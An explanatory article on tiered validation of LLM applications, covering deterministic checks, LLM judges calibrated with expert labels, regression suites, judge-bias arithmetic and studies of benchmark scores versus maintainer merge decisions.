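# Tiered validation of LLM applications: automated checks during development, expert annotation for final claims

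## What tiered validation is and why expert time is rationed

Tiered validation is a way of testing software that relies on a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text in response to text. The team rates the software's outputs using several methods that differ greatly in cost. Cheap automatic methods run on each new version during development. Experts in the software's field rate far fewer outputs, mainly to support a final claim, which is a statement about the finished system's quality that others will rely on, such as a published result or a decision to release. Each layer of evaluation is a tier, and tiers differ in who or what does the rating and how much each rating costs.

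An LLM application is a product that combines a language model with written instructions (the prompt), search over an organisation's own documents, tools the model can call, and ordinary program code. Its quality is distinct from the quality of the model inside it. In *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their courses for engineers, Husain and Shankar (2026) give the example of an assistant that cancels orders. The assistant has to pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on a public test of graduate-level science is little evidence that it will do either. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people building such products, also separates model-level from product-level evaluation. One of its cases is a system that transcribes clinical conversations, where a small error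 can reverse a diagnosis.

Ordinary software tests only partly work for LLM applications. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists the reasons. The same request can produce slightly different outputs on different runs, even at settings that should remove randomness. Two differently worded answers may be equally right. Users seldom spell out what they count as a good answer, and the company that supplies the model may change it without announcing a new version. A test that looks for one expected string will therefore reject many good answers, and a person or a model has to read the text to judge much of what matters.

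### The tiers

The cheapest tier consists of deterministic checks, which are tests in ordinary code that always give the same result for the same output. They can confirm that a reply stays under a word limit, or that an appointment the assistant claims to have booked exists in the database. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends using code wherever it is sufficient, because it is fast and easy to debug. However, these checks are brittle and reject valid answers in forms the programmer did not foresee.

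The next tier is the LLM judge, a language model that the team has prompted or trained to rate the application's outputs, often simply as pass or fail. A judge can apply criteria that are hard to code, such as whether a reply answers the patient's question, but it can be wrong, and judges have systematic biases. The tier above is the expert label, a rating of one output by a person qualified in the application's field, such as a clinician for medical replies. The last tier is observation in use, in which the team monitors live traffic, reviews complaints, and runs trials that give different users different versions. This reveals failures nobody thought to test for, but only after they have reached users, few of whom explain what went wrong.

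According to rough figures Commey gathered from the literature, 1,000 ratings cost about one cent when code compares outputs with an exact expected answer, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge, and $1,000 or more with human raters. They take seconds, hours and days respectively. A judge therefore costs at least a thousand times as much as code, and human raters cost at least twenty times as much as a judge. Scarce specialists cost even more. The judge price excludes the work of building and maintaining the judge, which Husain and Shankar expect to require at least 100 labelled examples and weekly upkeep.

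Teams do combine the tiers in practice, though they still rely most on human review. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, LLM applications that carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 31 with a deployed system who answered the question on evaluation, 74% used human review, 52% an LLM judge and 42% rule-based checks, with multiple answers allowed. In interviews by the same researchers, every team with a judge also used human review. Some had the judge score its own confidence, then sent experts the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the confident ones. The survey's percentages are a rough guide, because it is small, dates from 2025 and probably leans towards the researchers' own networks. An earlier study at Microsoft, which van der Maden and colleagues cite, similarly found that teams there put 76.6% of their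 effort into manual testing.

Anthropic's guide advises running automated tests on every change and reserving systematic human studies for calibrating LLM judges and for rating outputs where human consensus is the only standard available. It compares the tiers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes of another. This works only to the extent that the tiers miss different failures. If a judge's instructions rest on the same misunderstanding as the code, the judge will miss the resulting failures.

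### An invented example

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. All the numbers here are invented. The assistant drafts one reply to each of 5,000 test messages. A reply is acceptable if a clinician would approve it for sending, and 70% of the drafts truly are. Rating a reply costs $20 with a clinician and $0.02 with an LLM judge.

Having clinicians rate every reply would cost $100,000, compared with $100 for the judge. Over twenty versions of the assistant, the totals would be $2 million and $2,000, and no hospital will pay $2 million to test small changes to the prompt. Having clinicians rate a random sample of 200 replies costs $4,000, which the team can afford occasionally.

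However, the judge makes mistakes. It passes 95% of the acceptable replies (its sensitivity) and fails 60% of the unacceptable ones (its specificity), so it wrongly passes the other 40%. Applied to all 5,000 replies, these rates give the following counts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 3,325 | 175 | 3,500 |
| Truly unacceptable | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
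| All replies | 3,925 | 1,075 | 5,000 |

The judge passes 3,925 of 5,000 replies, or 78.5%, but the true pass rate is 70%. Its errors do not cancel out because it passes 600 bad replies and rejects only 175 good ones. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is the judge bias, which is the judge's average score minus the average score experts would give the same outputs.

A team could easily miss this if it looked only at the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Here the judge and the clinicians agree on 3,325 passes and 900 fails, an agreement rate of 84.5%, but passing every reply unread would give 70%. The agreement rate also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If 90% of the replies were acceptable, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would agree with clinicians 91.5% of the time and still pass four in ten of the bad replies.

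Bias is error that remains no matter how many outputs a team rates. Variance is the scatter that comes from which outputs happen to be sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In the example, the main problem is variance for the clinician ratings and bias for the judge ratings. If the team drew many random samples of 200 replies for clinicians to rate, about 95% of those samples would give an acceptable share between 64% and 76%, a wide range centred on the true share. If the team instead ran the judge on many fresh sets of 5,000 messages, about 95% of the results would fall between 77.4% and 79.6%, a much narrower range that excludes the true share. Buying ten times as many judge ratings would only narrow that range further around 78.5%.

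### Comparing versions and measuring quality

During development, a team mostly wants to know whether the last change helped, so it measures the difference between two versions. Before a release or a publication, it needs to know how good the finished system is, which is an absolute level of quality. A judge's errors affect these two measurements quite differently.

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, set out the arithmetic in describing how Meta evaluates assistants that answer customers on behalf of businesses. On average, a judge's pass rate equals the rate at which it passes bad outputs, plus the true rate multiplied by the gap between its pass rates for good and for bad outputs. In the hospital's case that gap is 95% minus 40%, so:

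judge's pass rate = 0.40 + 0.55 × true rate

With a true rate of 0.70 this gives 0.785, the 78.5% in the table. If a better prompt raises the true rate from 70% to 76%, the judge's figure rises from 78.5% to 81.8%. The constant 0.40 cancels when the team subtracts one figure from the other, so the measured gain is only 55% of the true gain, or 3.3 points instead of 6. The direction is still correct, which is nearly all a team needs if it only has to choose between two prompts. But the shrinkage makes small improvements harder to tell from noise.

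The same judge is not adequate for a final claim. If the hospital had decided to release the assistant once 75% of its replies were acceptable, the judge's estimate of 78.5% would have met that threshold even though the true rate was 70%. Some variance is acceptable in a claim about an absolute rate if the team states the margin of error, but a bias of unknown size is not. Even a modest number of expert labels is therefore valuable, either alone or to correct the judge's estimate statistically.

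A biased judge can still be used to compare versions, provided its error rates stay the same from one version to the next. A new prompt might make the assistant sound more assured without making it more correct. If the judge then passes 50% of the unacceptable replies instead of 40%, its figure rises to 81.5% while the true rate stays at 70%. On the dashboard, this looks almost exactly like the real improvement above. Luo and Gao therefore call for re-estimating a judge's error rates after changes to the product, its traffic, the rating guidelines, or the judge's prompt or underlying model.

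A judge can also fail at both questions. The multiplier 0.55, which Luo and Gao call the net detection rate, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When it is zero, the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, so a change in its pass rate doesn't show even whether the application got better or worse. One set of judges at Meta had been in production for more than a year when auditors first checked its verdicts on live traffic against independently reviewed human labels. On failures caused by the assistant rather than by gaps in the business's data, its net detection rate was −0.022, no better than chance, although the metrics for each component had looked acceptable. The rate rose to 0.55 over later audits as the company revised its judges and guidelines. Expert labels are therefore useful in development too, because without some of them a team cannot know whether its judge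 can tell good outputs from bad. The human review process used for comparison scored 0.611 on the same scale, so people also make mistakes. The hospital example ignores human error by treating the clinicians' verdict as the truth.

The trade-off between cheap, biased scores and expensive, trustworthy ones predates LLMs. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation adopted automatic metrics such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), which score a text by the words it shares with a reference text and cost almost nothing to run. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined metric scores on all outputs with human ratings of a sample. This removed the bias but saved only 7–13% of the human labels, and they proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same metric and raters. The savings were small because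 the metrics correlated too weakly with human judgement (0.31 for single answers on one question-answering system) and the human ratings were themselves noisy. One alternative they suggested was to look for ways to rank systems reliably instead of estimating absolute scores. LLM judges have since improved the trade-off, and Commey puts their typical correlation with human ratings at 0.70 to 0.85.

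### How one team divided the work

Expert ratings are scarce for reasons beyond the cost per label. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) examines these reasons closely in one project. Szymanski joined a three-person development team at a private American university for twelve weeks in the summer of 2025, observed its work for 70.8 hours, and took part in its meetings. The team was building a chatbot to advise faculty on teaching. Its experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give such advice in person. The researchers interviewed both the developers and the experts.

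The team relied heavily on experts at first, then moved work away from them step by step. It wanted to record real consultations, but recording threatened the trust those conversations depend on. Four staged consultations produced too little material and took too much cleaning. The team then built a simulated instructor that posed questions in a chat window, and 18 paid experts produced more than 130 dialogues with it. These were too few to train the chatbot, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them, which nobody had time to evaluate directly. Even willing experts could get through only two or three of the simulated conversations at a sitting before the repetition tired them.

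The developers decided early that an LLM judge should apply criteria set by experts. They had drafted their own criteria from published advice on good practice but found them generic. One developer guessed that these would get them to six out of ten and that expert input could raise this to nine. Pairs of experts then worked on revising the draft in three 90-minute workshops. The experts saw the judge's scores beside the chatbot's answers and disagreed with some of them. They could not see how changing a criterion would affect the scores, and most of their revisions were small.

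The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, to compare their ratings with the judge's. An expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and justify it. This soon proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them roughly how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, which by then were partly the developers' own. They noticed that small additions to the prompt could still shift the judge's scores.

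Who rated what depended on who was available. Szymanski and colleagues do not report how often the developers or the judge agreed with the experts, so it is unknown how much was lost by relying on them instead. This may have mattered little for the team's immediate purpose, which was to compare its chatbot with a standard GPT model. The developers considered dropping criteria on which most scores were perfect, since these could not distinguish the two systems. Dropping them is sensible when choosing between systems, but it would give a misleading measure of one system's quality, because a criterion that every answer meets still counts towards how good the answers are. The study covers one team at one university and ends before the chatbot went into use, so it does not show how common such shortcuts are or what problems they cause later.

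## Deterministic checks and test suites

A team can run deterministic checks on every output of every version, but only for properties that somebody can state exactly. The table lists example checks for the hospital's assistant and what remains unknown after an output passes each one.

| Kind of check | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The draft has a greeting, a body and a sign-off in separate fields, and stays under 200 words | Whether the text makes sense |
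| Required or forbidden content | A draft that mentions chest pain includes the emergency number | Whether the advice around the number is right |
| Citations | Every leaflet the draft links to exists in the hospital's library | Whether the leaflet supports the advice |
| Numbers | Every dose in the draft appears in the patient's record | Whether the dose belongs to the right drug |
| Unit tests | The function that works out refill dates returns the right date for twelve known prescriptions | How it behaves on other prescriptions |
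| End state | After a patient cancels, the booking system no longer holds the appointment | Whether the reply explained the cancellation |

Citations matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a set of documents and the model answers from the results. Code can confirm that an answer contains a citation and that the cited document exists, but not that the document supports the claim. In Commey's example, an answer about aspirin's side effects makes four claims, and the retrieved text supports three of them. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but is not in the text, and someone has to read both the answer and the text to notice.

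Checking an agent's end state avoids the common mistake of prescribing the steps it must take. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected approach that is correct. Some steps do matter in themselves. Anthropic's sample test for a customer who wants a refund checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that it paid out no more than $100.

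### A regression suite, step by step

A regression suite is a fixed set of test inputs with checks attached. The team reruns it after each change to find out whether anything has stopped working.

The first step is to collect cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as entries in a bug tracker. Suppose the hospital's assistant once offered a patient an appointment on a public holiday. That patient's message becomes a test input, and the check verifies that the clinic is open on any date offered in the draft. The team also adds messages that request a day when the clinic is open, and checks that the assistant offers the appointment. Without these, an assistant that never offered any date would pass.

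The team then tests the check itself. It writes a reply that a clinician would approve and confirms that the reply passes, which proves that the task is solvable. It also confirms that the original faulty draft fails. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a shared set of tasks for comparing models) for coding agents and applies the same idea to tests that the agents write. A test for a bug fix has to fail on the code from before the fix, or it does not detect the bug.

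Each run needs a clean start. Anthropic describes a nightly test suite for a coding agent in which a script makes a fresh copy of the project for every test. The script deletes the tests from that copy so the agent cannot see the checks on its work, then adds the instruction file from the version under test. Anthropic's example of a change worth testing is an edit that shortens the instruction file to fit on a page and accidentally drops a line.

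Someone then has to read the failures. A failed test can mean that the assistant got worse, that the check is too strict, or that the task is unclear. When a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises first suspecting that the task is flawed. If the assistant is at fault, the developers change the prompt, the search or the model and rerun the whole suite, since a fix for one case can break another. They also add new failures from live use to the suite, along with harder tests once the assistant passes them reliably. A regression suite's pass rate should therefore stay close to 100%.

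Requiring a 100% pass rate can block harmless changes because a model's outputs vary between runs. Suppose a suite has 50 tests and a sound version of the assistant passes each of them 99% of the time. It passes all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a rule that blocks a change after any failure would block four in ten harmless changes. A rule that tolerated two failures would block only 1.4% of them, but it would also let through a change that broke one test permanently. Rerunning the failed tests usually shows whether a feature is broken, because a broken feature fails again and a chance failure rarely recurs. Google advises tracking pass rates over batches of runs instead of blocking changes based on a single run.

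Small suites also detect only large changes. Commey's rough guideline is 400 to 600 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in pass rate. That range is suitable for pass rates around 90%. At the hospital's 70% pass rate, the standard formula for two separate samples gives about 1,250 cases per version.

### A generic prompt improvement that backfired

Commey's experiments show why a team should rerun the whole suite after even an apparently harmless edit. They accompany a proposed minimum standard, the Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite (MVES), under which a team keeps a test set, automatic checks, a record of prompt and model versions, and a sample of human ratings. Commey tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. The models had to extract data as JSON (a structured format that other programs can read), answer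 questions from supplied sources with citations, and follow instructions such as a required number of bullet points. Each check was simple code, and a case had to pass all of its checks.

Each model ran with a minimal baseline prompt and with several generic additions to it. One appended general rules to the user's request. Another was a full "improved" system prompt (standing instructions placed before the request). A third gave general guidance that explicitly preserved each task's own format and source requirements. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

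| Model and task | Baseline | Appended rules | Full improved prompt | Compatible guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The full improved prompt fixed extraction in both models, but Llama lost three cases on cited answers and Qwen lost ten. A team that looked only at totals would have missed these losses, because Llama's total rose from 39 to 68 of 90 cases and Qwen's from 50 to 65. With the appended rules, Qwen's total barely changed, from 50 to 48, even though it gained 18 cases on extraction and lost 17 on cited answers. The same rules slightly raised Llama's score on cited answers, so one model's results don't reliably predict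 another's.

With 30 cases per task, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Commey's 95% intervals for Llama's cited answers overlap heavily (46–78% for the baseline and 36–70% for the full prompt). Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is much too large to be due to chance.

The improved prompt's gains on extraction depend on how strict the check was. The check accepted a reply only if all of it was valid JSON, and replies to the baseline prompt often included explanations or formatting marks. In an earlier run with Llama 3, the baseline did better, passing all 20 extraction cases while the improved prompt passed 18. A difference in strictness may explain the reversal, though the set of cases also changed. A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same reply, but what the programmer chooses to accept can determine which prompt looks better.

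### The arithmetic of running checks in sequence

Teams often run the cheapest check first and send only the outputs that pass to the next tier. With three such gates:

expected cost per output = c1 + s1 × c2 + s1 × s2 × c3

Here c is the cost of running a gate on one output, and s is the share of outputs reaching the gate that pass it.

For the hospital, code checks cost $0.00001 per draft (Commey's one cent per thousand), the judge $0.02 and a clinician $20. Suppose the code checks pass 95% of acceptable drafts and 70% of unacceptable ones, so that s1, the share of all drafts they pass, is 87.5%. The judge passes 95% of acceptable drafts and 40% of unacceptable ones, as before. If its mistakes are independent of the code's, it passes 81.8% of the drafts that reach it, which is s2. The total cost is $14.33 per draft, or about $71,700 for all 5,000.

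Nearly all of that pays for clinicians. The two automatic gates cut the clinicians' bill by only 28%, because most of the drafts are good and pass. Even with filtering, expert review is too expensive to use during development, and the hospital still has to rate a sample. The code checks save just $12.50 in judge fees, but they are still worth running. A check this cheap pays for itself if it rejects more than one draft in 2,000, and it can catch errors that the judge misses, such as a link to a leaflet that does not exist.

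Every gate also rejects some good outputs, and these losses compound. If three gates each keep 95% of the good outputs and their mistakes are independent, 0.95³, or about 86%, will pass all three. The hospital would lose 499 of its 3,500 acceptable drafts. The loss would be only 5% if all three gates wrongly rejected the same drafts, and 15% if no two gates wrongly rejected the same draft. The same arithmetic applies to checks within one tier, where ten checks that each reject 1% of good outputs will together reject nearly 10%.

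Filtering also raises the share of acceptable drafts. The code checks and the judge leave 3,159 acceptable and 420 unacceptable drafts, so clinicians who rated only those would find 88% acceptable, although the rate across all the assistant's drafts is 70%.

### How much a pass is worth

Software offers unusually good evidence on this question because many projects have both thorough tests and maintainers, the developers who read the same work and decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with maintainers' judgments.

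In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the tests that the projects' developers had written for these tasks, and its changes passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Researchers then read 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged that maintainers could not merge any of them into the projects as they stood. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not do its core job correctly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

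Poor documentation and missing tests were about as common among the changes that passed as among those that failed. Passing was evidence that the code worked, but little evidence of its quality in other respects. But four changes are a tiny sample. If half of all passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than many teams need.

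METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with actual maintainers and many more code changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that grades each change by running the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

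Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns an observed rate of 34% into 50%. Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated scores before this correction and 24.2 points below after it. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

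The correction uses the same arithmetic as the one for the hospital's judge, with a maintainer in the judge's place. If maintainers accept 68% of the changes that deserve merging and none of the others, the observed rate is 0.68 times the true rate. If they sometimes accept a change they should reject, the corrected rate is too high and the real gap is wider. The 68% is based on 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the resulting uncertainty. Sampling error puts the figure between about 55% and 81%, so an observed 34% could correspond to a true rate anywhere from 42% to 62%.

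METR found that reading the score as the share of problems for which maintainers would accept the agent's solution greatly overestimates that share. It does not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

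A constant gap between automated scores and merge rates would do little harm when a team only compares versions. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field when they came out.

### Correct work that tests reject

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems.

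In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. One problem's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not specify. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws. All of these problems had passed an earlier screening in which three experts reviewed every problem.

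METR, by contrast, assumed in its March study that every change that failed the tests was invalid. When maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes, they found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. The two results are compatible. OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are most likely, and the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark. METR's 27 issues were not a random sample, and even if they had been, one in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

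Faulty tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

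Loosening a test to accept more good solutions usually makes it accept more bad ones too. FrontierCode tries to reduce both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances by devoting much more expert time to each task. Cognition, which publishes FrontierCode and makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers build tasks from their own projects, taking more than 40 hours per task. The maintainers also wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A change that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and lesser faults lower the score.

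Lu and colleagues describe how task writers tested their own criteria. Each writer first tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, to find gaps, and then with a valid solution of a different design, to find criteria that were too strict. If a change uses different function names from those the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests before they run. Code also checks that the change stays within a size limit and touches only permitted files.

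Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October, with 43% more essential requirements. Some cover work that a careful developer would infer from the request, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Its lead over Kimi K3, the lowest scorer of the eight models compared, grew from 10.4 to 27.8 points, so the stricter criteria also separated the models more clearly.

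A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of changes met every essential requirement, since changes that meet them all can still lose points. The score is not a merge rate, because FrontierCode uses written criteria in place of a maintainer's judgement of each change. Past merge decisions would also have been an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the original had missed. FrontierCode uses an LLM judge to assess readability and adherence to a project's conventions, so part of each score depends on how closely that judge agrees with the maintainers.

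## Building an LLM judge from expert labels

When code cannot check a property, such as whether a draft reply agrees with the patient's record, an LLM judge is useful only if its verdicts match an expert's. Building one therefore starts with an expert reading outputs.

### From an expert's notes to criteria

Husain and Shankar describe a procedure in *AI Evals*, based on their experience with engineering teams rather than on controlled comparisons. One expert reads at least 30 outputs and writes free-form notes on anything that looks wrong, including faults the model did not cause, such as a missing feature. Where one mistake leads to others, the expert notes the first. A language model helps only after this reading, because earlier suggestions could steer the expert's judgement. It searches a pool of about 100 varied outputs for similar failures, which the expert accepts or rejects. The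 expert stops reading when new outputs reveal no new kinds of failure.

The guide advises against writing detailed criteria before this reading. Reviewers working through a checklist can overlook problems not on it, and people revise their idea of a good answer as they read more answers. For example, a support agent might pass every refund request to a human, as company policy requires, and a reviewer might notice only after several conversations that customers find this frustrating.

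The expert then groups the notes and counts the failures in each group. A language model can propose groups, but it may merge problems that need different fixes, for example by filing "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under login issues. At the hospital, the notes "says the antibiotic course is over, but four days are left" and "mentions a scan the patient never had" might form a group called "contradicts the record".

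Many kinds of failure do not need a judge. Developers can fix some by adding a missing instruction, and code can catch others. A judge is worth building for persistent failures that people can notice only by reading the text. *AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, because a judge that looks for everything at once is harder to align with the expert, and its verdicts make it less clear what to fix.

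### Writing the prompt

For each criterion, the expert labels outputs as pass or fail and writes a critique explaining the verdict. According to hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a critique should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The guide reproduces a judge prompt from Honeycomb, whose assistant turns plain-English requests into queries in the company's own query language. The prompt includes a description of the language, guidelines, and three example queries with an expert's critiques and verdicts. In one example, the user asked for counts per hour, but the query covered a single hour. The expert failed it because a useful hourly pattern needs at least ten hours of data. The request didn't include this requirement, and a developer without the expert's experience would probably have passed the query.

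A prompt for the hospital's "contradicts the record" criterion could follow the same pattern:

```
Check a draft reply to a hospital patient for one fault: a
statement about the patient's own care that the record
contradicts or does not support. Ignore tone, length and
general medical advice.

Example 1. The record shows a ten-day antibiotic course with
four days left. The draft says the course is finished.
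Critique: The draft contradicts the record. A patient who
believed it would stop the tablets four days early.
Verdict: FAIL

Example 2. The record shows a blood test on 3 May and no
result. The draft says the result has not arrived.
Critique: The record supports this. The draft leaves out the
date of the test, but the patient did not ask for it.
Verdict: PASS

Patient's message: {message}
Relevant entries from the record: {record}
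Draft reply: {draft}

For each statement about the patient's care, quote the entry
that supports or contradicts it. Then write a critique, and
finish with PASS or FAIL.
```

The passing example shows the limit of the criterion. Without it, a judge might fail drafts for harmless omissions. Common mistakes listed on hamel.dev include writing very short critiques, choosing examples that are too similar, and leaving out information the expert used to decide.

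At Honeycomb, the expert reviewed the judge's critiques in a spreadsheet and the developer revised the judge's prompt. After three rounds, the judge and the expert agreed on more than 90% of queries, about half of which were bad. This figure comes from the tuning, so agreement on new queries could be lower. The expert also said that reading the judge's reasoning had revealed inconsistencies in his own verdicts on edge cases. That can improve the labels, but agreement can also rise because the expert has moved towards the judge. For a final test, the expert should therefore label outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

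### Pass or fail, graded scales and pairs

*AI Evals* recommends pass-or-fail labels over a scale from 1 to 5, because raters disagree about where a 3 becomes a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. To measure partial success, the guide suggests asking several yes-or-no questions, such as one for each of five facts the answer should include.

Scores on a scale can depend heavily on who gives them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges rated answers from two versions of an AI coach for dental-hygiene students, mostly on five-level scales from 0 to 1. One version's average score for correctness ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no judge put the two versions more than 0.04 apart. Judges also disagreed on yes-or-no questions, flagging between 3.5% and 21.5% of that version's answers as containing invented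 claims. Pass-or-fail disagreements are easier to investigate, because either one of the two raters is wrong or the criterion is unclear. However, a trivial fault and a dangerous one both count as a fail unless the team gives them separate criteria.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. This works well for choosing between two prompts, and it can detect improvements too small to turn a fail into a pass. It does not measure absolute quality, because the better reply may still be unfit to send.

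### What the judge has to see

A draft that wrongly tells a patient the antibiotics are finished can still read well, so a judge can't detect the error without the patient's record. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of such missing material by running the same judges on the same texts with and without the source each text was supposed to follow. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give one. A judge that received only this reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. With the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

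Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance, and the hospital's invented judge (95% and 60%) scores 0.775. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but every judge did far better with the document than any judge did without it, so a better model is a poor substitute for the missing document.

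Extra material can also make the judge less accurate. On news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of correct sentences as wrong without the original article and 31% with it. When it was given a good human-written summary as well as the article, the share rose to 70%. Many different summaries of an article can be good, and the judge seems to have flagged correct sentences because the reference summary left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. Replies to patients are more like summaries because many different replies can be good, so showing the judge one reference reply per message could make it fail others that are also good.

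The judge needs only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. With these it found 98% as many errors as with the full text and raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring a cited sentence for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point. The hospital asks for quotations in its prompt for this reason.

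A judge also needs to see the rules that the application had to follow. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the user's request without its requirements on format and wording, then had models revise their answers using the judge's comments. The share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points, whereas it rose by about 6 when the models were told to revise without any comments. If a hospital's judge has not seen the instructions in the system prompt, feeding its comments back to the assistant could make the drafts worse in the same way.

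The results on the 1,100 claims are the most reliable, because human labels decided the scores. The figures on summaries, partial sources and citations depend on a language model that matched the judges' complaints to known errors, and no person checked its matches. Giving judges the source did not always help much, and on summaries of long documents it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The researchers had set numerical targets in advance for 81 predictions, and only 32 met them. Most contrasts between judges with and without the source held up, but most of the quantitative predictions from the researchers' theory failed.

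### Dividing the labels

*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 expert labels per judge, split into three sets. The team can use 10% to 20% of the labelled outputs as examples in the judge's prompt. It uses another 40% to 45% for tuning, running the judge on them, reading its disagreements with the expert and revising the prompt. The team does not look at the rest until the prompt is final. Each revision fits the prompt a little more closely to the tuning outputs, even if the prompt includes none of them, so only the last set gives a fair estimate of the judge's performance on new outputs.

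The guide also recommends 30 to 50 passes and as many fails in both the tuning set and the final set. This takes at least about 135 labels, because with only 100, each set would have 45 outputs, too few for 30 of each. Failures are usually harder to find than passes. If one hospital draft in ten contradicts the record, clinicians would have to read about 750 random drafts to find 75 failures, which would cost $15,000. If developers search for suspicious drafts first, and half of those they send to the clinicians are failures, 150 drafts are enough and the cost is $3,000. The team cannot use such a set to estimate how often the assistant fails, because the developers chose the mix. The judge will also look better than it is if the search finds mainly blatant failures, so the team should include some random drafts too.

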